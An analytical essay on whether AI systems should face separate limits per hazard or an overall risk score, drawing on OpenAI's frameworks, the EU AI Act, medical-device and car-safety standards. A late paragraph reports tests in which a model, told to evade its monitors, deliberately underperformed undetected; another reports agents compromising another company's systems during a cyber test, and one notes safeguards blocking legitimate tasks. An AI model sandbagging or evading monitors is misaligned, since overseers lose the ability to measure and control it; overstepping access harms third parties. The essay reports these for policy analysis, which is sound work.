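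Safeguards for different hazards overlap considerably, however. OpenAI uses many of the same refusal methods and monitoring systems for biology and cybersecurity. Shah and colleagues group risks mainly by cause, because the same safeguards often work across domains. They distinguish misuse by a person, harm the AI system knowingly causes, honest mistakes, and harms that arise from the interaction of many people or systems. Defences against misuse, such as limiting access to approved users, can protect against both hackers and bioterrorists. This overlap makes differences in safeguards a weaker argument for separate limits than differences in severity, since a shared safeguard may be sufficient for one hazard and inadequate for another.

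### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links specific capabilities to specific safety measures, as Koessler and colleagues describe. For chemical and biological weapons, the company has two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI placed Astra at roughly the same level in this domain, although each company defines its own thresholds, so their ratings are not exactly equivalent.

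The critical capability levels in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve the same purpose. Shah and colleagues explain that to set such thresholds, researchers first describe realistic ways someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm. They then design tests for the abilities needed to cause that harm and decide what score would indicate danger. If a system scores lower, Google DeepMind can argue that it is safe because it cannot cause the harm.

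Once a system has a dangerous capability, the company needs evidence that its safeguards work. A "red team" of testers tries to get past them. To make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might put in, the testers are given advantages, which may include knowing exactly how the safeguards work or facing a weakened version. Shah and colleagues concede that these exercises measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that researchers cannot yet convert this difficulty into an overall level of risk. A single score based on expected harm would require that conversion.

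### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in any category. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out this rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself).

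OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed more delays. The company had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to Astra's capabilities and to the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber test, so the Critical threshold does not fully explain the delays.

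OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

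The company's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any advice. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 more to adapt its attack to the official release. It went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were less clear. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Because the Critical threshold refers specifically to well-protected systems, this evidence could have supported a rating of High, but OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

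In AI self-improvement, Astra remained below High. It solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days, but this was still under the indicative threshold. Astra's three ratings were Critical, High and below High. If OpenAI had scored these levels as 2, 1 and 0 and averaged them, Astra would have been rated High overall, and the additional safeguards that OpenAI requires while it develops a Critical model would not have applied.

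OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restrictions on what most users could do in cybersecurity. The default version completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working attack to prove that a flaw was real. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for people who defend computer systems, the model completed 92%. Biology researchers have a separate access programme with its own conditions. OpenAI could not have determined which functions to restrict, or for whom, from a single verdict on the whole model.

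The restrictions did have drawbacks outside cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The restrictions are also incomplete. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on monitoring and other safeguards to catch the rest.

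### Developers as their own judges

A serious objection to these frameworks, which are the main example of separate limits for AI, is that the developer chooses the categories, sets the limits, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own model has passed. An independent certifier would avoid some of these problems.

The choice of categories matters because a hazard without a category has no limit. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed solutions from society as a whole. It still restricts political manipulation through its other policies. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework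 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society must respond too, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the risk.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. It said that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk by itself. This is reasonable, but it means that whether a hazard gets a limit depends partly on how easily a company can measure it.

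*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers for concentrating on catastrophic misuse and proposes eight categories of risk, including discrimination, economic disruption and persuasion. Its "toxicity" category includes sexual images of people who did not consent to them, so it would cover many of the Grok images. OpenAI's framework would not cover them, because the harm falls far below what it defines as severe. OpenAI deals with sexual content through other policies and tests, which lack the framework's formal thresholds.

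Limits have changed as well. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, and now asks whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. We cannot know whether Astra would have met the earlier standard, because that depends on how OpenAI would have scored its safeguards. But "medium or lower" was at least a level on a defined scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another online critique, calls the new standard for High "super vague" and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough.

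The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first establish that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

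Astra exposed a further weakness, which was that OpenAI had not defined in advance what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, with Astra already close to that rating, it was still promising a revision. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the rule depends on whether those controls were adequate for a Critical model. Without a defined standard, OpenAI was free to decide that they were.

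In Astra's system card, OpenAI also replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capabilities with three new ones. It said the thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The change made no difference to Astra's rating, because Astra was also far below the thresholds on the retired tests. It scored 0% against a threshold of 30% on one and 11% against 90% on the other.

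Koessler and colleagues think setting limits in advance can help prevent motivated reasoning, in which a company decides that a risk is acceptable because it wants to release the product. They warn that limits on estimated risk can encourage companies to produce low estimates. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, while Raman and colleagues want a wider range of people to deliberate about the limits and want them to include a margin for uncertainty.

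None of this favours a single score, because a developer that grades itself could choose convenient weights as easily as convenient categories, and outsiders would find a change of weights harder to notice than the removal of persuasion as a category. The record is also mixed, since OpenAI gave its flagship model the highest cyber rating even though Irregular's results gave some grounds for a lower one. The objection is a strong argument for independent certifiers, who could still keep the hazards separate, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems.

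### Changes since October 2026

OpenAI has since added more reviews, but it still judges itself. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, explains that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company had held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

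Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each new capability threshold. The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI described as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

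This would be a limit on general ability, unlike the thresholds for biology or cybersecurity. It could restrain a model with dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test. But perplexity doesn't distinguish skill in virology from skill in hacking, so it could not indicate which safeguards a model needed. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in Greek, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check the values that OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

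Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model's behaviour. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, and it deliberately underperformed without being caught. Astra hasn't been shown to do this without being told to, but a model that did could appear to be below every capability threshold.

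## The case for requiring both

A system can stay within its limit for every hazard and still be too dangerous overall. Suppose a hospital robot has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious injury in a given year. A regulator might accept any one of these risks, but together they give the robot about a 2% chance of seriously injuring someone each year. A 1.8% limit on total risk would reject this robot. That limit alone would still accept a robot whose entire 1.5% risk came from one hazard, which would be 15 times as likely to cause a serious injury as any hazard in the first robot.

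If a certifier requires both kinds of limit, a system passes only if

rᵢ ≤ Lᵢ/mᵢ in every category i, and T ≤ L₀

where T is the overall risk and L₀ is the limit on it. T can be a number, such as a pooled rate or an estimate of expected harm, but in practice it is often a judgement by people who have looked at all the results. The second condition can turn a pass into a fail. It cannot rescue a system that exceeds its limit for some hazard.

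### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Article 9(5), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable after these measures. The provider should first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also inform the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them.

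Article 9 does not set an acceptable level of risk or a method for deriving the overall risk from the separate ones. It requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define beforehand. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, the article therefore excludes from the "overall" residual risk any harm that the provider can do nothing about.

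None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two starting dates, both of which lawmakers postponed in 2026. From 2 December 2027, the requirement will cover stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and credit. From 2 August 2028, it will also cover AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices.

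According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the main reason for the first delay was that technical standards were not ready. In May 2023, the European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but they missed an August 2025 deadline. An agreed method of judging overall risk would most obviously belong in these standards, so for now providers have to find their own method.

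The text of the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes some exceptions. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendments also remove machinery from the direct scope of these rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

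Companies that must already manage risk under another EU law may combine the two processes. This matters for makers of medical devices, who have made both kinds of judgement for years.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group that wrote the 2019 third edition, describes how it works in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*.

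The manufacturer begins with a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. It then lists the device's hazards and the sequences of events through which each could hurt someone, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can split the probability of harm into two parts:

P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that the situation leads to harm. For example, if a pump's alarm fails in 1 in 1,000 uses and 1 in 50 of these failures injures a patient, the probability of injury is 1 in 50,000 per use.

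Many manufacturers place each risk on a chart of probability against severity. Van Vroonhoven's example has five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, and four of severity, from minor to fatal. The chart has three zones, for negligible risks, unacceptable risks and, in the middle, risks the manufacturer should try to reduce further. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer changes the design if it can, adds protective measures if it can't, and relies on warnings and instructions as a last resort. If a risk is still too high and nothing more is practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the device's benefits outweigh it. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

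Once every risk has passed, the manufacturer evaluates them all together. Van Vroonhoven explains that several small risks can add up to an unexpectedly big one, for instance when a device has too many risks in the middle zone. He also mentions a single protective measure that controls two independent risks. An AI developer faces a similar problem if it relies on the same refusal training to prevent help with both weapons and cyber attacks.

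The second step has been difficult to define. Under the 2007 edition, a manufacturer first compared the overall residual risk with its criteria, and considered the device's benefits only if the risk was too high. Van Vroonhoven writes that it was unclear which criteria to use, which individual risks to include, and whether benefits could count from the start. The 2019 edition replaced this with a single evaluation of the overall risk in relation to the benefits. The manufacturer must choose its method and criteria in advance and write them into its plan. These criteria can differ from those for individual risks.

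A manufacturer may collect data and literature on similar devices and ask a team of experts from several fields, who know how such devices are used, to judge the overall risk. The standard's companion guide, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), offers "possible approaches" without prescribing one. If the team finds the overall risk too high, the manufacturer has to add controls, change the device or narrow its intended use. Even if the device passes, the manufacturer must tell users about any significant risks that remain.

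Two features of this process are hard to apply to AI. A team that evaluates a new infusion pump can compare it with pumps that hospitals have used for decades, but there is no such record for a model with abilities that no earlier model had. Patients who bear the risk of a medical device also usually benefit from it, while the people an AI system harms often do not. Article 9(5) requires the overall risk to be acceptable but does not mention benefits, so it is unclear how far a provider may count them.

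### Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and being powerful does not by itself make a general-purpose chatbot "high-risk" under the Act. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to comply with these separate rules. The Code's safety chapter deals with "systemic risks", which are specific to the most capable models. Its lead drafters assumed these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

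The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's official English text. Under Commitment 4, a signatory must define "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, though they may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the signatory always has to plan for the next level of danger. If tiers do not suit a particular risk, the signatory may use other criteria, except for certain risks the Code specifies.

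The signatory applies these criteria with a safety margin to decide whether each systemic risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges them all acceptable. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

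The Code is much more specific about individual risks than about overall risk. It doesn't require tiers for overall risk. Instead, signatories apply their criteria to each systemic risk to decide both whether that risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable. A company could therefore argue that a model is acceptable overall if each of its risks is acceptable. The hospital robot example shows why this doesn't follow. The Code requires the company to justify its reasoning, so the AI Office could challenge such an argument.

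Under the Code, the risks often can't be added up, because signatories may express their estimates in words. For example, a "moderate" risk of cyber attack and a "critical" risk of biological weapons have no obvious sum.

Developers' frameworks have so far focused on individual risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code's rules on acceptable risk with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI versions it uses date from spring 2025, before the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August.

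OpenAI still used its 2025 framework for GPT-6 Astra, and that framework sets no limit on its three tracked risks combined. The company's leadership made a single decision to release the model, but such a decision can be made by checking three ratings in turn without considering the total. The AI Office can find out more easily than the public whether signatories do more than this, because they must show it their unredacted frameworks.

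Even so, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

### Screening before ranking

Another way to combine the two approaches is to set a separate limit for each hazard, then rank only the systems that meet every limit. Buyers get an overall score for each of those systems, and good results on other hazards cannot make up for a failure on one.

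Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose this method in *ADMITBench* for language models that advise industrial plant operators. They judge each action a model recommends, because a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still give dangerous advice. For example, it might recognise that a reactor has lost cooling but recommend a step that relies on a faulty sensor or that only a human operator may take. Each recommendation goes through seven tiers of checks.

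| Tier | Question | Use |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record of the recommendation complete and valid? | Pass or fail |
| T1 | Is the evidence available, valid and consistent with the state of the plant? | Pass or fail |
| T2 | Does the advice address the relevant hazard, or pass the decision to someone who can? | Pass or fail |
| T3 | Do the procedures and the model's authority allow this action? | Pass or fail |
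| T4 | Are the predicted physical consequences acceptable? | Pass or fail |
| T5 | How useful is the action compared with other acceptable ones? | Ranking |
| T6 | Can a reviewer reconstruct the verdict? | Audit |

A recommendation that fails any of the first five tiers gets no overall score. For the others, the score is

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

where each s is a score between 0 and 1 for the tier with the same number. Suppose one recommendation passes every tier and scores 0.7 on all five. Another scores 1 on everything except T3, where it scores 0 because the model has exceeded its authority. A plain weighted mean would put the second recommendation ahead, by 0.80 to 0.70. Under ADMITBench, only the first has a score.

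Misra and colleagues treat this score as secondary. Their main result lists the verdict on each of the seven tiers and every check the recommendation failed. They do not claim that their weights are right for every plant, and they advise anyone comparing scores to report how the results change under other plausible weights.

Leaving failures out of a model's average score can hide them. Suppose model X fails on 40 of 100 recommendations and averages 0.85 on the other 60, while model Y passes on all 100 and averages 0.75. X has the higher average because its failures don't count. Misra and colleagues guard against this by asking for the number of failures at each tier. But to certify a model, rather than a single recommendation, someone would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

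Screening before ranking also differs from Article 9(5) of the AI Act in setting no limit on overall risk. An action that barely passes every check remains eligible, however low its score. A certifier who wanted to follow the Act could add a check on overall risk before the ranking.

ADMITBench is still a draft and includes no results for any language model. Its two plant profiles, for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, come from the same project. The verdicts also depend on human-written rules, so a mistake in a plant's safety rules could let a dangerous action through. ADMITBench shows that engineers can turn the idea into a working procedure, but there is no evidence yet that the procedure makes plants safer.

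### Objections to an overall judgement

Strict enough limits on each hazard can keep the total risk low, but they also reject some robots whose total risk is already low. To keep the hospital robot's total risk to 1% this way, a regulator could lower the limit for each of the 20 hazards from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. This would reject a robot with one hazard at 1 in 1,000 and almost no other risk, even though its total would be far below 1%. With a limit on the total as well, the regulator can keep the looser limit for each hazard and still reject a robot that comes close to it on all 20.

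This argument works when someone can add up the risks. When the overall judgement rests on expert opinion, that judgement may become a formality. A team that has just approved each hazard separately has little reason to reject the whole system, particularly if the team works for the company that wants to sell it. The history of ISO 14971 partly supports this worry, since for over a decade its users worked with an edition that left the criteria for the overall judgement unclear.

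The opposite worry is that the overall judgement will matter too much. Separate limits are attractive partly because they leave assessors little room for favouritism or wishful thinking, and an open question about "overall" risk would allow more of both. An assessor could use it to block a company for bad reasons. A developer could use it to defend lax limits on individual hazards by arguing that the total risk is acceptable.

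Supporters of requiring both can reply that a careless overall judgement does no harm to safety as long as the separate limits stay the same, because a system must still meet them. At worst, the judgement lets through systems that would have passed under the separate limits alone. This seems right, but only if the two decisions are kept apart. Under ISO 14971, for example, a manufacturer can already use benefits to justify an individual risk that is otherwise too high, before it considers the total.

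The usual remedy for too much discretion is to fix the method and criteria in advance, as ISO 14971 now requires. The Code of Practice also requires developers to write down how they will judge overall risk, but it lets them finalise their framework as late as two weeks before releasing a model. By then they will probably know most of the test results and could choose criteria that the model meets. A certifier could require developers to finalise the framework before testing starts.

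A certifier could also adopt a rough rule that needs no common scale, such as rejecting any system that comes within 20% of its limit on more than three hazards. Both thresholds would be arbitrary, and the rule would treat a narrow pass on defamation the same as a narrow pass on weapons. But it would reject a system that barely passes on everything, and outsiders could check whether the certifier had followed it.

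## Whether a good result on one hazard can offset a bad result on another

Averaging scores across hazards allows a system to offset unsafe answers about weapons by giving fewer unsafe answers about fraud. A buyer choosing between two systems that are both safe enough may accept this, but a certifier cannot, because the certifier has to establish that the system stays within its limit on weapons.

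### The masking proposition

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a short theorem about this. The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, where thousands of correctly read words can hide one misplaced decimal point. The algebra applies to any weighted average

S = w₁q₁ + … + wₖqₖ

in which every result q lies between 0 and 1 (higher is better), every weight is positive and the weights sum to 1. Choose any category j as the critical one. There are then always two systems, A and B, such that A has the higher overall score and B has the better result in category j.

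To prove this, suppose A has a perfect result of 1 in every category except j, where it has 0, so its overall score is 1 − wⱼ. Suppose B has the same result b in every category, so its overall score is b. Since 1 − wⱼ is greater than zero, we can choose b strictly between 0 and 1 − wⱼ. A then has the higher overall score, although it has the worst possible result in the critical category and B does not.

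With 12 equally weighted categories, A scores 92%, so it would outrank B even if B scored 90% in every category. A could still outrank B if the critical category had more weight. If weapons had 90% of the weight, for example, A would score 10% and B could score 5%. But nobody would certify either of those systems. This points to a weakness in the theorem, which proves that misleading pairs exist but not how often real systems form one.

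A certifier may want to know how bad one category can be when the average is good. If the weighted average violation rate is R, the rate in a category with weight wᵢ can be at most R/wᵢ, because no other category can have a rate below zero. With 12 equally weighted categories and an average of 0.5%, the weapons rate could be as high as 6%.

A low enough composite score can certify that every category is within its limit, although Lonkar concludes that a composite score cannot certify a limit by itself. For example, an average of 0.083% over 12 equally weighted categories guarantees that none exceeds 1%. But a certifier who relied on this would have to reject a system with a rate of 0.5% in every category, which is only half the limit. Checking each category directly avoids such needless rejections.

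Lonkar would still use a composite score to rank systems that have met every limit, as ADMITBench does for advice to plant operators.

### Geometric means, floors and lowest results

A composite indicator is a number that combines measures of different things. The best-known example is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. If the measures are combined in an arithmetic mean, the weights determine how large a gain on one measure offsets a given loss on another. People who choose the weights often think of them as measures of importance and may not notice the trade-offs they have set.

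*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) questions whether a high result on one task should compensate for a low one on another. It compares the arithmetic mean with other rules for combining results on two collections of language tests, using 30 systems for GLUE and 22 for its harder successor, SuperGLUE.

The geometric mean is the mildest alternative. The United Nations adopted it for the Human Development Index in 2010, partly so that a poor result in one dimension would count for more. But using it makes little difference when safe shares are close to 100%. With 12 equally weighted categories, an arithmetic mean of 99% allows a violation rate of up to 12% in one category, while a geometric mean of 99% allows up to 11.4%. On both GLUE and SuperGLUE, the seven best systems were also the same under either mean, though the full rankings differed.

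Requiring a minimum score in each category is stricter. Rofin and colleagues test a softer version that measures how far a system falls short of a minimum score of 0.95, so scores above the minimum earn no extra credit. On SuperGLUE, this rule and the arithmetic mean selected the same top five systems. On GLUE, their bottom fives had no systems in common. The softer rule still allows some offsetting, because a smaller shortfall on one task can make up for a larger one on another.

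A hard limit on each hazard prevents a good result on one from offsetting a bad result on another, but it can make certification depend on tiny differences. If the limit is 1%, a system with a rate of 0.99% passes and one with 1.01% fails, although the difference is probably noise. The more limits there are, the more often a good system will exceed one by chance.

Ranking systems by their lowest result is the strictest alternative to averaging. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, compared the two methods on HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard with 54 models and 10 tests. The rankings were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.89, but no model was in the top five of both. On another leaderboard, with 22 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 5th by mean to 12th by lowest result because it scored only 0.28 on a hard mathematics test.

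These results are weaker evidence of hidden failures than they seem. One of the HELM Lite tests scores translations by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Good translations often have low BLEU scores because there are many ways to translate a sentence. The researchers report a lowest result of 0.26 on this test, while leading models score above 0.9 on some others. A ranking by lowest result may depend heavily on translation because its scores tend to be lower. A certifier would have the same problem comparing hazards that need different limits.

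Scoring a system by its lowest result also ignores every other category. A developer who halves a system's fraud rate gets no credit if weapons is still the worst category. Gilda and Gilda anticipate the objection that this rule is too conservative, and treat the rule as one end of a family of rules that sort the results from best to worst and weight them by position. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the last position gives the lowest result.

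Gilda and Gilda give the example of a model that scores 0.95 for fluency, 0.92 for reasoning, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. The mean is 0.79. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with the largest weight on the lowest score, would give 0.71. Gilda and Gilda ask evaluators to choose and disclose how much weight to give low scores instead of using the mean by default, and they recommend using the lowest score alone where safety is critical.

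They defend scoring by the lowest result mainly when one failure makes the other results meaningless. For example, coherence does not make a false statement any better. Most hazard categories do not depend on each other this way. A system's refusal to help with weapons still has value even if the system helps with fraud. The stronger reason to check each hazard is that certifying a system means promising that it meets every limit.

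### Arrow's theorem and rankings of AI systems

Another way to avoid exchange rates is to ignore the size of the scores and treat each test as a voter that ranks the systems. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences, has found serious obstacles to this. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the most famous result in 1950. With at least three candidates and two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

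- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If every voter ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter always determines the outcome.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects to show the difficulty. It ranks three models by accuracy, speed and brevity on questions about formal logic.

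| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Ranking models by their average place avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others even when nothing about those two has changed. On world history, GPT-3.5 ranked below Claude 3 Opus until the researchers added Llama 2 to the comparison, and then GPT-3.5 ranked above Claude 3 Opus. Adding a model caused reversals like this in 44 subjects.

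Gordienko and colleagues then look for patterns in the data under which majority voting works. They prove that any one of three is sufficient, provided that the number of measures is odd for the first two:

- The models can be lined up, for instance by size, so that each measure has one best point and models rank lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- In any set of models, one group ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest on every measure.
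- Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

These patterns are more common when the measures are alike. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking every time with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. In another collection, OpenML, only 4 of 80 datasets had one of the three patterns, although 40 still produced a well-behaved ranking. None of these measures is a hazard category, but the results suggest that a ranking over several hazards would be more trustworthy if systems that do well on one also tend to do well on the others.

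Arrow's theorem does not apply to the all-must-pass rule, because the rule compares each system with fixed limits instead of with other systems. The rule can't produce a cycle, and testing another system can't change a verdict. But it doesn't rank the systems that pass, so it breaks Arrow's third condition whenever system A does better than system B in every category and both are within the limits.

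The theorem is not a good argument against weighted averages either, because it concerns rules that use only the order of the results, and an average also uses their size. When Rofin and colleagues added systems to GLUE one at a time, the arithmetic and geometric means never changed the order of the original two, while one rule based on rank changed it about nine times per run. Averages are more stable only because someone has already put the results on a common scale.

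### The US rating: a weighted average

Car safety programmes have faced the same choice for decades. By 2005, programmes in other countries already summarised or combined at least some of their crash results, according to *Vehicle Safety*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office. In 2008, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal regulator, set out an overall rating of one to five stars for the US programme in *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program*.

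Test dummies provide an estimated injury risk for each seat in a frontal crash, a side crash with a moving barrier and a side crash with a pole. NHTSA also estimates the chance that the car rolls over in a single-vehicle crash. It divides each risk by a baseline of 15%, which was about the average for the driver of a 2008 car in the frontal test. The overall score is

V = (5F + 4S + 3R) / 12

where F, S and R are the relative risks for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers. A car gets five stars if V is below 0.67 and four if it is at least 0.67 but below 1.

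NHTSA's car safety rating is compensatory, so a fall of four percentage points in frontal injury risk makes up for a rise of five points in side injury risk. NHTSA weighted each type of crash by its share of injuries to people wearing seat belts, so the rating resembles the expected-harm score that supporters of a single AI score want. Regulators can calculate such weights for cars from large injury databases, but no comparable data exist for chatbots.

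Even with this data, NHTSA had to make judgements. It needed a common scale, so it treated the chance of a rollover as if it were an injury risk. General Motors proposed giving the driver's seat more weight because passenger seats are often empty. This would have reflected expected harm more closely, but NHTSA gave the seats equal weight, arguing that manufacturers would otherwise have less reason to protect passengers.

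The frontal result depends on the car's weight, so it is valid only for comparing cars of similar weight. Combining the results also extended this limit to the overall rating, even though the side and rollover results, taken separately, can be compared across all cars.

Several organisations warned NHTSA that an overall rating could hide bad results. NHTSA agreed to publish the individual ratings as well.

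| Result | Risk | Weight in overall score | Stars for this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, frontal crash | 8% | 20.8% | 5 |
| Front passenger, frontal crash | 8% | 20.8% | 5 |
| Driver, side barrier | 6% | 13.3% | 5 |
| Driver, pole | 35% | 3.3% | 2 |
| Rear passenger, side barrier | 8% | 16.7% | 5 |
| Rollover | 9% | 25.0% | 5 |

The car got two stars in the pole test, but its good barrier results outweigh that, so its combined side rating is five stars. Its overall score of 0.59 also earns five stars. A buyer would find the two-star result only by looking up the pole test.

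### Euro NCAP: a minimum for each star

Euro NCAP, the European counterpart of the US programme, used to give cars separate star ratings for protecting adults, children and pedestrians. In *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP*, Van Ratingen (2008), who led the organisation, explained why it was about to replace these with a single rating. Cars had become so good at protecting adults that this hid slower progress in protecting pedestrians. Separate ratings had let manufacturers neglect pedestrian protection, because they could still advertise a car's five stars for protecting adults.

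The new rating, which began in 2009, used a weighted average of four areas. Protection of adults counted for 50%, protection of children and pedestrians for 20% each, and safety equipment such as stability control for 10%. To earn a given number of stars, a car needed a high enough average and also had to reach the minimum for that star level in every area.

A car that scored 95% for adults, 90% for children, 30% for pedestrians and 100% for equipment would have a weighted average of 81.5%, which on its own was high enough for five stars in any year. But Euro NCAP also set minimums for each category, which it raised in steps to give manufacturers time to adapt. The five-star minimum for pedestrians was 25% in 2009, 40% in 2010 and 60% in 2012. The same car would therefore have earned five stars in 2009, four in 2010 and three in 2012.

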